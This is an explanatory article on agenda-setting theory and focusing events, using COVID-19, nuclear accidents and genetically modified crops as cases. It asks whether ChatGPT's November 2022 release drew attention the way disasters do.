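# ChatGPT's Launch as a Focusing Event: How Sudden Technology Releases Draw Public Attention

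## What is a focusing event, and how does it fit into agenda-setting theory?

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a subject at nearly the same time. Earthquakes, oil spills, plane crashes and terrorist attacks are the usual examples. The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 in his research on agenda setting, the process by which some subjects gain attention and others, often no less serious, do not. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, later defined it more strictly, and most research on disasters now uses his definition.

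It is unclear whether the term "focusing event" fits the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI put online on 30 November 2022. The release was not a disaster, and OpenAI chose the date. But Kingdon's original idea covered more than disasters, and theorists still disagree about how much of that breadth to keep.

### The media, public and policy agendas

In agenda-setting research, an agenda is the list of subjects receiving serious attention at a given time. The media, the public and policymakers each have one. Researchers measure the media agenda by the amount and prominence of news coverage, the public agenda by polls in which people name the most important problem facing the country, and the policy agenda by counts of official activity such as bills, hearings and speeches in the legislature. All three lists are short because time and attention are limited, and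 a subject can rank high on one list and be missing from another.

The best-known evidence that one agenda can shape another comes from the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered the key issues with what those voters' news sources had covered. They drew names at random from the registration lists of five precincts and, between 18 September and 6 October, interviewed 100 people who had not firmly decided how to vote, reasoning that they would be the most open to campaign news. Each person named the two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, the researchers coded the political content of nine outlets: four newspapers from Durham and Raleigh, the *New York Times*, *Time*,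 *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They separated major items, such as a front-page lead or a television story of at least 45 seconds, from minor ones.

The correlation between the emphasis in news items and voters' judgments was +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect step. These values are surprisingly high, but they call for some caution. The paper's tables list only five substantive issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and if the correlation runs over those five, high values come fairly easily. The correlation for major items also varied by outlet, at .96 for the *New York Times* and .30 for *Newsweek*.

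McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove an agenda-setting effect, but they argued against three rival explanations. The first was selective perception, the idea that voters noticed mainly the news about their own candidate. Among the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate, the issues they listed matched the news as a whole better than the news about their favourite in 18 of 24 comparisons. The second was that voters and editors were reacting to the same events, but few voters see a presidential campaign except through the media. The third was that editors might have been following their readers. McCombs and Shaw pointed out that five of the nine outlets were national and none came from Chapel Hill. This last reply is the weakest, since Chapel Hill's worries in 1968 were presumably much like everyone else's. Because the study covered a single period, it cannot show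 whether the news or the voters' priorities changed first.

They claimed that the press influences what people pay attention to, which they distinguished from influencing people's opinions. They quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The usual psychological explanation, given in Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, is ease of recall. When asked for the most important problem, people name the first one that comes to mind, which is typically the one the news has covered most. Making a problem that easy to recall ordinarily takes a very large number of stories about it, which a focusing event can generate in days.

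The step from the public agenda to the policy agenda is less dependable. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, reports Schiff's (2024) finding that public attention to AI on social media led the attention of American policymakers only when people discussed AI's economic side. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics over the same period.

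### Kingdon's three streams

To learn why officials take up some issues and not others, Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He built on the older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding arise separately and meet more or less by chance. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he reduced this model to three streams.

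The problem stream holds conditions that people have come to think the government should fix. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists refine whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the party balance, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. The streams develop largely independently. Occasionally, for a short period, someone can join a recognised problem to an available solution while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called this period a policy window, and he called the people who wait for such windows, or try to create them, policy entrepreneurs.

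The USA Patriot Act, for example, contained many provisions that the American political right had wanted for years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Birkland (2019) points out in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. The attacks created both a problem and the political conditions for acting on it, and the solution already existed.

An open window does not guarantee policy change. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift dramatically while policy stays the same, because policymakers must also be willing and able to solve the problem. Signé reports that Herweg and colleagues (2015) later split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, from which a proposal emerges, and a decision window, in which its backers must still overcome vetoes and win enough party votes.

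Focusing events belong to the problem stream, where Kingdon set them beside two quieter sources of information. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, describe these as indicators (statistics such as unemployment or crime rates) and feedback (what officials learn from programmes already running). Kingdon thought that numbers alone often fail to move anyone and that problems need "a little push". He named three kinds of push:

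- a crisis or disaster, such as the crash of a DC-10 airliner in Chicago in 1979, the year in which all the mentions of air accidents in his transport interviews occurred;
- "a powerful symbol that catches on", such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine;
- the personal experience of a policymaker, as when (to invent a case) a legislator's child falls ill with a neglected disease.

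He also held that a focusing event rarely works alone and needs what he called an accompaniment, some idea or worry already in circulation. Concentrated harm also helps an event draw attention. An airliner crash that kills two hundred people gets attention that the same number of deaths scattered over the roads does not, although flying is safer than driving. Repetition has a similar effect. A mid-air collision over San Diego had come only months before the Chicago crash, and two accidents so close together look like a trend rather than a fluke.

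### Birkland's narrower definition

Birkland kept only the first of Kingdon's three kinds of focusing event, dropping symbols and personal experiences. In the 2019 paper, he explains that these are not events because they have no definite time and place. Advocates promote symbols constantly, and a symbol catches on because it captures something people already half sense, so it reinforces an existing trend more than it starts one. A disaster happens at a specific time and place, and it reaches the agenda whether or not anyone was ready for it.

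The definition comes from Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo and colleagues quote it in full, and it has five conditions.

A focusing event is sudden. Specialists may expect an earthquake on a given fault some day, but its time and place must surprise generalists, meaning elected officials, ordinary reporters and the public. Suddenness also affects the debate afterwards, because officials who can call an event unforeseeable can blame chance instead of themselves.

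A focusing event is "relatively rare", but Birkland gives no threshold. He suspects that events stop focusing attention at some point as they become more frequent, so a large school shooting might now prompt less activity than a similar one did earlier.

A focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, so the definition includes near misses and warnings. Visible damage and sympathetic victims make an event easier for journalists to cover and for advocates to present as a policy failure.

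A focusing event harms, or could harm, a definable place or "community of interest", by which Birkland means a group that shares a stake but not necessarily a location. Everyone involved should be able to say where and when it happened, as they can with Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans and the Gulf Coast in 2005. The setting can also make an event more shocking. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, television viewers saw oil-covered wildlife in a place they thought of as untouched wilderness. Birkland doubts that a spill in an industrial port would have shocked them as much.

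Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, so an industry or agency that would have preferred to keep the matter among specialists has no time to do so before the public finds out.

An event that meets all five conditions is still only a *potential* focusing event. Birkland chose that word because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will draw. In his own research, he looked for effects over the two years after an event. If researchers applied the term only to events that had already come to dominate the agenda, the claim that focusing events dominate the agenda would be true by definition. By choosing events for their features first and measuring attention afterwards, they can find that some drew little. Birkland acknowledges that some bias remains because scholars tend to choose fields where disasters are common.

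A focusing event's effect on the agenda depends heavily on who is ready to use it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the events he studied changed which issues dominated their field, and that interest groups often worked to expand or contain the issue afterwards. Their success depended on the type of event and on how the groups in that field were organised. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups appeared before Congress more often and the oil industry less often. After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which did no visible damage, the nuclear industry came forward to argue that the safety systems had worked.

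Birkland now expects a focusing event to widen the range of proposals at first. He used to assume that an event reveals causes and so narrows the debate to a few sensible remedies, but by 2019 he thought this at best incomplete. The hijackers of September 2001 succeeded by carrying simple weapons through checkpoints and breaking into unlocked cockpits, yet the debate that followed went beyond those two failings to almost every idea about aviation security that anyone had raised before, including bomb detection and checks on airport staff. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and underfunded schools, while Congress passed what it had the power to pass, chiefly harsher penalties and money for school security. Birkland expects the range to shrink as time passes and the impractical proposals drop out, which means that defenders of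 the status quo can often win by waiting.

### How attention fades: Downs's cycle

Waiting works because public attention does not last. The classic account of its decline, which is older than Kingdon's book, is *Up and Down with Ecology* by the economist Anthony Downs (1972). Downs argued that American concern about domestic problems follows a regular course that has little to do with whether the problems are getting better or worse. He called this course the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

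1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are often worse now than they will be when people finally notice.
2. Then comes "alarmed discovery", often after some dramatic series of events, together with "euphoric enthusiasm" about how quickly society can put things right.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, in money and in sacrifices. They also see that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars cause smog, and people like having cars.
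4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject out of mind, others are just bored, and by this time another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue lives on in a kind of twilight with occasional revivals. Any agencies and programmes founded during the excitement usually survive, so the issue keeps more attention than it had at the start.

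Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting. An event can make such a problem exciting for a while. Downs's example was the urban riots of the 1960s, which held public attention while they were on television every night and lost it when the riots stopped.

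He offered no measurements, and his main case was the environment. Thirteen years later, Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested whether the pattern holds more widely. They recorded every founding, replacement and abolition of a US federal organisation that they could find between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 events in all, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak, and the peaks came at different times: public works and agriculture in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, energy and health in the 1970s. The share of an area's activity that fell in its peak decade ranged from 67 percent for the environment to 29 percent for natural resources. The lower figure is not much of a peak, since an even spread over five decades would put 20 percent in each.

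Peters and Hogwood found that, among areas whose peak came in the middle of the period, activity after the peak ran on average 66 percent above its earlier level, which agrees with Downs's claim that an issue never quite returns to obscurity. Much of this later activity consisted of replacing organisations that the first surge had created. In commerce, replacements made up 38 percent of events in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs leaves unclear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government acts. If the public discovers them afterwards, the surge has already produced agencies with budgets and staff, which do not disappear when people lose interest.

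Peters and Hogwood compared this activity with public concern, using 79 Gallup polls that had asked about the country's most important problem. Public concern and organisational activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve policy areas. Activity peaked a decade after concern in four areas, and before it only in social welfare. So the cycle seems to extend beyond the environment, at least as a pattern in what governments do. The study is a much weaker test of what Downs said about the public, because a wave of concern that rises and falls within two years does not show up in a ten-year average. Peters and Hogwood also warned that issues driven by outside events, such as wars and energy crises, need not follow his stages, in which attention fades partly because people get bored.

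Birkland's theory overlaps with the cycle, since a focusing event can bring on alarmed discovery, but its account of the outcome is less pessimistic. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a law that outlasted the public's interest in oil spills.

### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain a different puzzle, why most policies hardly change for years and then a few change abruptly. They called their theory punctuated equilibrium, after the idea in biology that species stay much the same for long stretches between bursts of change. As Signé summarises it, the stability comes from policy monopolies, arrangements that fix both how people understand an issue and which institutions decide it. While everyone regards an issue as a technical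 matter for specialists, outsiders have little reason to intervene and no obvious place to do so. The monopoly breaks when new participants get in, often by taking the issue to a more sympathetic forum, such as from a legislature to the courts. Attention helps them because, on Baumgartner and Jones's evidence, more attention to a public problem usually means more criticism, which draws in more critics. The theory counts disasters, important court rulings and political shifts as shocks that can start this process. On this view, an event's effect depends heavily on the condition of the monopoly it hits, so two similar accidents can have quite different consequences.

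### COVID-19 as a test of the definition

In 2020, commentators and academics began calling the COVID-19 pandemic a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, examined whether it was one. They asked separately how far the disease dominated the media and policy agendas and whether it had the features in Birkland's definition.

The researchers counted quarterly mentions of COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu and Ebola in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members of Congress say on the floor, from 1995 through the third quarter of 2020. They then estimated how the number of mentions changed with the number of human cases in each outbreak. COVID-19 dwarfed the rest. They report that an increase of one standard deviation in its cases, about 1.73 million people, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Congressional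 Record* and over 300 percent more stories in the *Times*.

Those percentages look too low. The COVID-19 coefficients, 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the newspaper, come from a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts in which a coefficient normally acts on the logarithm of the expected count. Raising e to those powers gives about 2 and about 30, which would mean a doubling in Congress and a thirtyfold increase in the newspaper. Either way, the pandemic filled both agendas, and the press reacted far more strongly than Congress. The estimate is based on only nine months of the disease. The earlier outbreaks also drew much more notice per case. The corresponding step for avian influenza was only about eight patients, yet it was associated with a clear rise in congressional mentions.

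On the second question, the pandemic mostly failed to meet the criteria. It was rare and clearly harmful, but it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is. Doctors identified the disease in Wuhan in December 2019, the first American case came on 20 January 2020, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February. The pandemic was global, so it had no definable location. Policymakers and the public also did not learn of it at the same time. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December, American health agencies were issuing protocols and activating response teams by 4 and 7 January, and the *New York Times* ran its first report on 6 January. That gap is only a few days, so the stronger evidence is that heavy coverage did not begin until February and March, when officials had already been at work for weeks.

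An event can therefore dominate the agendas without being a focusing event in Birkland's sense. A large surge of attention after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would not settle whether the release meets that definition.

Congress responded quickly to the pandemic, enacting eleven laws between March and August 2020, including a 2 trillion dollar relief package. DeLeo and colleagues hesitate to call this the kind of change a focusing event can bring, because nearly all of it was relief in the form of money, testing and looser rules for existing programmes. None of the laws reorganised public health to prevent the next pandemic, as governments rebuilt aviation security after 2001. The researchers thought such reform was likely once the emergency had passed, but they were writing while it was still under way.

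DeLeo and colleagues address the poor fit by no longer treating indicators and events as opposites. Case numbers that rise fast enough start to act like an event, and people respond more to milestones, such as the first 100,000 deaths, than to the daily count. They therefore sort crises by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. SARS in 2003 was fast and short, like most disasters in the older literature, and they expect little learning from such crises because they leave the agenda so soon. Avian influenza was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare. The scattered Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s were slow and short, and American policymakers mostly ignored them. COVID-19 was fast and long, and DeLeo and colleagues argue that this kind of crisis can open several policy windows one after another, each for a different problem it has exposed.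 In their view, neither speed nor duration is enough to produce reform, because the decision to act is still political.

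## How did nuclear accidents change attention and policy?

Researchers on agenda setting have studied nuclear power more closely than any other technology. Their main cases are the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. News of each accident reached many countries that had their own reactors and quite different political conditions, so researchers can compare how those countries responded, which a local disaster does not allow. Attention rose in almost all of them, but policy changed in only some.

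### What Birkland measured in Congress

In *After Disaster*, Birkland used testimony at congressional hearings to track the policy agenda. He measured how much the agenda on a subject grew around each event, then compared that growth with the event's size, such as deaths or the value of damaged property, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. For most disasters, more damage and more news coverage went with more attention to the problem, according to the book summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. But the politics that followed differed considerably between earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

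The main difference between the two natural hazards was that earthquakes had an organised community of seismologists and engineers, who used each earthquake to argue for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so the hearings dealt more with relief for the places hit. Neither hazard had an industry that people could blame, or a movement organised against one.

Oil and nuclear power had both, yet the oil industry kept away from Congress after the *Exxon Valdez* spill while the nuclear industry came forward after Three Mile Island. Even the oil companies that did testify talked about spills in general and avoided naming the one in Alaska. Birkland gives two reasons. By all accounts Three Mile Island killed no one, so the nuclear industry could present it as a success for "defense in depth", its term for layered backup safety systems. Nuclear politics had also become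 extremely polarised by the late 1970s, and the accident gave opponents and supporters another example for arguments they already had. Congress produced nothing after Three Mile Island as concrete as its 1990 oil spill law.

This comparison has limits. The United States has had only one nuclear accident of that size, so Birkland's nuclear result is based on little more than one case. He also acknowledges that his models measured how much attention an event drew but not what people said about it.

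### A decline that began before Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. AIP's *Looking Back* (2009) describes the five anxious days that followed, as operators and federal officials realised how serious the accident was. Many people believe this accident ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States.

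American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. They ordered 231 through 1974 and only 15 afterwards, none of them after the accident. Nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases of a policy monopoly, in this case a closed arrangement between the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress. They found that this monopoly had already collapsed by 1974, replaced by several committees and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, whereas the new body only regulated it. By then the public image of nuclear power had also shifted from cheap and abundant energy to a risk that needed control.

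Public opinion shifted abruptly after the accident. An American poll just before it found 53 percent in favour of building more nuclear plants and 29 percent against, but afterwards a majority was against, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985). However, the building programme had already stalled while the public still supported it, which suggests that costs, falling forecasts of electricity demand and regulation had done more to stop it than fear of accidents.

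Three Mile Island affected American policy most clearly through regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and later stated that the accident had "permanently changed both the nuclear industry and the NRC". The industry also founded its own institute to inspect plants. These changes are compatible with Birkland's finding of few concrete results, because he was looking at Congress. Most of them did not need a new law, so a count of hearings or statutes would miss them.

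The accident also affected policy in Sweden. The Social Democrats had resisted a referendum on nuclear power but agreed to one within days. After the vote in March 1980, parliament resolved to close all the country's reactors by 2010, a deadline it later abandoned.

### Gamson and Modigliani's interpretive packages

Birkland's counts left out how the media explained nuclear power. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced these explanations in the American media since 1945. They called each competing explanation an interpretive package. At the centre of a package is a frame, an organising idea of what the issue is about. The package also includes metaphors, catchphrases, historical examples and images that evoke the frame, along with arguments about causes, consequences and principles. A package does not have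 to take one side, because people who share a frame can disagree about what to do.

They coded four kinds of material: television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns. Since they could not practically read four decades of material, they sampled periods when events had prompted a burst of commentary, from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953 to Chernobyl. Cartoons and columns were useful because cartoonists and columnists interpret events openly, while news reporters tend to do so through their choice of words and pictures.

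The oldest package was "progress", in which nuclear power is the next step in technological development and its opponents are timid people who would have rejected electric light too. Del Pero (2015), in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’*, quotes their description of it in a history of Three Mile Island. The oil embargo of 1973 encouraged a second favourable package, "energy independence". The critical packages came mostly in the 1970s:

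- "public accountability", in which companies and captured regulators conceal dangers from the people who bear them;
- "soft paths", in which nuclear power belongs to a wasteful and centralised way of life;
- "not cost effective", in which the plants are simply a bad investment;
- "runaway", in which people have released something they cannot control and will eventually pay for it.

A seventh, "devil's bargain", combined the benefits of the favourable packages with the fatalism of "runaway".

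Gamson and Modigliani argued that a package can do well because it fits themes already strong in the culture, has active sponsors, or suits journalists' working habits. Friends of the Earth, for example, sponsored "soft paths", and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's organisation promoted "public accountability". "Runaway" had no such sponsor, but it suited cartoonists, who could draw a monster or a genie.

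By the time of Three Mile Island, journalists already had critical explanations to draw on. "Public accountability" and "runaway" became the leading ones, and Big Think's *Going Nuclear* cites a *Time* cover that showed the plant under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". The press then looked for similar faults at plants across the country and reported construction flaws, incompetence and bad management. Chernobyl strengthened the same explanations.

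Supporters of the "progress" package did not give it up, either. They interpreted Three Mile Island as proof that safety systems worked, and they blamed Chernobyl on a Soviet design that lacked the heavy containment building of American plants. Gamson and Modigliani expected this, because a package lasts only if it can accommodate new events, and a flexible one can accommodate even a disaster that seems to refute it.

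Their coding does not measure how much of this the public absorbed, and people also draw on experience and conversation. They treated media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems that help explain each other, and did not try to prove that one caused the other. Still, their account helps explain why support had begun to fall before Three Mile Island, when no famous accident had occurred but packages critical of nuclear power were already spreading.

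### The accident that few people noticed

The most revealing case in their study is an accident that drew very little interest from the national press. On 5 October 1966, a loose piece of metal caused a partial meltdown in the Fermi-1 reactor, which the utility Detroit Edison ran near Detroit. The Los Angeles Times' *50 years after 'we almost lost Detroit'* (2016) recounts that inspectors found no escaped radioactivity and no injuries.

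Gamson and Modigliani argue that no other frame competed with "progress" in 1966. Americans worried about atomic bombs but thought of nuclear power separately, and there was hardly any organised opposition to it. Reporters therefore had no ready-made story that treated the accident as a warning, and saw it as a technical fault that engineers were dealing with.

The accident's later reception supports them. In 1975, when an anti-nuclear movement had become active, the journalist John Fuller published a book about the accident called *We Almost Lost Detroit*, and two years later the musician Gil Scott-Heron recorded a song with the same title. An audience was now ready to see the same facts from 1966 as evidence of danger.

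The comparison with Three Mile Island is not a fair test, though, because the two accidents differed in much more than how people could interpret them. Three Mile Island released some radioactive gas. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. For days, officials disagreed in public about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. At Fermi, there was no evacuation for news crews to film. The company and its regulator also knew about the accident before the public did, so it arguably fails Birkland's condition that both groups learn of an event at the same time.

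Two other accidents help separate these explanations. In October 1957, a fire at the Windscale reactor in north-west England released radioactive iodine, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. Newspapers covered the ban, so visible harm could get attention without a rival package. But no movement against nuclear power followed, and Britain continued with its plans to build reactors. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a cable fire that disabled much of the safety equipment. Critics already had their interpretation ready and often cited the fire, but it released no radioactivity beyond the plant and never held national attention the way Three Mile Island did.

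Together, these cases support a weaker claim than Fermi alone seems to support. A sufficiently alarming event can probably attract attention by itself, but existing criticism of a technology makes smaller events noticeable and gives people a reason to keep arguing about an event after the emergency is over. People had been debating the promise and dangers of AI for decades before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and some of the attention ChatGPT received may have depended on those debates.

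### Chernobyl and the countries under the cloud

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Officials and citizens in western Europe therefore learned of it at almost the same time, although Soviet officials knew before their public did. *Shifting public perceptions of nuclear risk* (1988) calls what followed the "largest uncontrolled experiment in risk perception and management ever conducted", because fallout levels, government advice and public reactions varied between countries.

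The political results varied just as much. Italians voted heavily against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, and Italy had shut its last reactor by 1990. France continued its nuclear programme. The British government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, less than a year after the accident.

Koopmans and Duyvendak used such differences to argue, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, that objective conditions and sudden grievances explain little about the strength of anti-nuclear movements unless political opportunities are also considered. France, for example, had substantial anti-nuclear groups, but its centralised state, weak courts and reliance on expert officials left them few ways to intervene. West German opponents could work through regional governments, courts and, from 1983, a Green Party in the federal parliament.

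In West Germany, much of Chernobyl's effect took years to appear. The government created an environment ministry within weeks but kept its reactors. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, resolved in August 1986 to abandon nuclear power within ten years. They won office with the Greens in 1998, and their government negotiated a phase-out that became law in 2002. Birkland's two-year period would cover the new ministry and the change in party policy, but not the law.

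### Fukushima and two opposite decisions

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Within weeks, WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms unrelated to the American company Gallup, surveyed more than 34,000 people in 47 countries. Overall, support for nuclear power fell from 57 to 49 percent and opposition rose from 32 to 43 percent. The earlier figures come from respondents' recollections of their views before the earthquake, so they are less reliable than a poll taken at the time. The results for four of the countries follow.

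| Country | In favour before, as recalled | In favour after | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 62% | 39% | Took all reactors offline for review, then restarted some |
| Germany | 34% | 26% | Closed eight reactors in 2011 and the rest by April 2023 |
| France | 66% | 58% | Kept nuclear power as its main source of electricity |
| United States | 53% | 47% | Licensed new reactors in February 2012 |

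Support for nuclear power fell by eight percentage points in both Germany and France, but the two governments responded in opposite ways, so the size of the shift cannot explain the difference. Prior opinion helps explain it, since two thirds of Germans already opposed nuclear power and two thirds of the French already supported it. But most Germans had also been opposed in 2010, when Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of twelve years.

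After Fukushima, Merkel suspended that extension within three days and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. On 27 March, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. In May, the Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. An ethics commission nevertheless recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and on 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to do so by the end of 2022.

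Germany's response closely fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Fukushima was the problem, the 2002 phase-out law was a solution that officials had already worked out, and elections made delay politically risky. The response depended very little on new technical information about German reactors. France had a much larger industry, with 58 reactors, and no recent phase-out law to restore. Its next president, François Hollande, promised to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity from about three quarters to half by 2025, but France later dropped that target.

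News coverage also differed between countries from the start. *Instrumentalizing Fukushima* (Kepplinger and Lemke, 2016) compared reporting in Germany, Switzerland, France and Britain. German and Swiss journalists focused more on the nuclear accident, connected it with reactors at home and published more calls to close them. French and British journalists gave relatively more space to the earthquake and tsunami. Switzerland also decided in 2011 to build no replacements for its reactors, so policy was consistent with coverage in all four countries, though journalists may have reflected their countries' politics as much as influenced them.

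*IS Symposium Presentation* (2026), a student project at the College of Wooster, offers slight evidence that newspapers hold on to their existing views. It sorted articles from two German newspapers by tone. In *Neues Deutschland*, a left-wing daily, eight of ten articles were negative before Fukushima and eight of ten after it. In the conservative-leaning *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, the number rose only from two in ten to three. Around Chernobyl, when *Neues Deutschland* was still the official paper of East Germany's ruling party, none of its six articles from before the accident was negative and only two of the ten from after it were. Samples this small can easily mislead, but the largest difference is between *Neues Deutschland*'s coverage in the two political eras.

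### How long opinions stayed changed

In several countries the drop in support lasted less than a year. Gallup found 57 percent of Americans in favour of nuclear power in the week before Fukushima and the same share in March 2012. Ipsos MORI's surveys for the nuclear industry's trade association found that British support for new reactors had fallen by roughly ten points by June 2011 and recovered by December. French opposition rose at first, but the increase did not last.

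Gamson and Modigliani had described a similar rebound after Three Mile Island, once the burst of publicity ended. They thought that heavy coverage makes frightening images easy to recall, and that support returns as those images fade. But support did not permanently return to its old level. Rosa and Dunlap's *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994) found that, from the early 1980s on, most Americans opposed building more plants. Several other things had changed by then, including the cost of reactors, so the accident alone cannot explain that longer trend.

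Public opinion took far longer to recover in Japan, where the accident forced people from their homes and contaminated farmland. In polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, supporters of restarting reactors did not outnumber opponents until February 2023, almost twelve years after the accident. By then, the war in Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, and concern about supply had become a reason to support restarts.

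The same shortage changed minds in Germany. Commetric's *How has nuclear energy's reputation evolved* (2022), an analysis by a company that sells media monitoring, describes a rapid shift in German opinion towards nuclear energy that year. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, whose Green Party had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, announced that Germany would extend its use of nuclear power through the winter. The operators had spent a decade preparing to close, and the last three reactors shut on 15 April 2023, after an extension of three and a half months. At that point, many more Germans wanted to keep them than in 2011.

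## Can a breakthrough draw attention as a disaster does?

A reactor accident becomes news because something has gone wrong. A breakthrough shows what a technology can do, usually before it has hurt anyone, so it lacks the damage and victims that, in Birkland's account, make an event easy to cover. Some breakthroughs have still filled front pages within a day, but others, including some that changed what millions of people ate, received only a handful of articles.

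### Genetically modified crops over 25 years

Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, tried to explain such differences by following one technology from its first appearance in the press. They collected the 767 articles that dealt substantially with genetically modified crops in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004, and recorded what kind of journalist wrote each one and how it presented the subject.

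Their model starts from Downs's issue-attention cycle, which critics had faulted for leaving the causes of the rise and fall vague. Nisbet and Huge proposed four:

- The place of decision. Regulators and their scientific advisers settle matters among a few participants, and little of it makes news. Congress and the White House let in many more people, who disagree in public.
- Lobbying. Those who benefit from the current rules describe the issue in technical terms, which discourages outsiders. Their opponents talk about ethics, conflict and unknown risks, which draws outsiders in.
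- Journalists' need for a story. A political reporter can follow a fight until a vote ends it. Research has no such ending, so a science writer waits for the next study and a business writer for the next merger. Newspapers also have more political reporters and give politics more space.
- Competition from other news.

In this model, a focusing event can move an issue from regulators to politicians and from specialist writers to political reporters, and coverage grows as the issue moves. Once politicians adopt a solution, they hand the details back to the regulators, and coverage shrinks.

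The two newspapers printed one article on the subject in 1978 and the next in 1983. Coverage rose slightly to 26 articles in 1986 and 31 in 1987, when the Reagan administration divided regulation among existing agencies and reporters found cases of companies and researchers releasing modified organisms without approval. It then stayed below 20 articles a year for most of the 1990s, even as the technology reached the market. The Food and Drug Administration approved a bioengineered hormone that makes cows give more milk, then a modified tomato, and Monsanto began selling soya that survives the company's weedkiller. Neither these events nor the news of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 raised coverage much. The newspapers ran only 33 articles on modified crops in total from 1995 through 1997.

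The large rise came in 1999 and 2000, and it began with a report of possible harm. In May 1999, a letter in the journal *Nature* reported that monarch butterflies had died in a laboratory after eating pollen from modified maize. Protests in Europe and at the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle followed. The peak came with StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals because it might cause allergic reactions in people. Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist, suspected that it had got into human food, so he sent taco shells to a laboratory and searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested. The *Washington Post* published the result on 18 September 2000, and Kraft recalled its taco shells four days later. Other companies eventually recalled millions of boxes.

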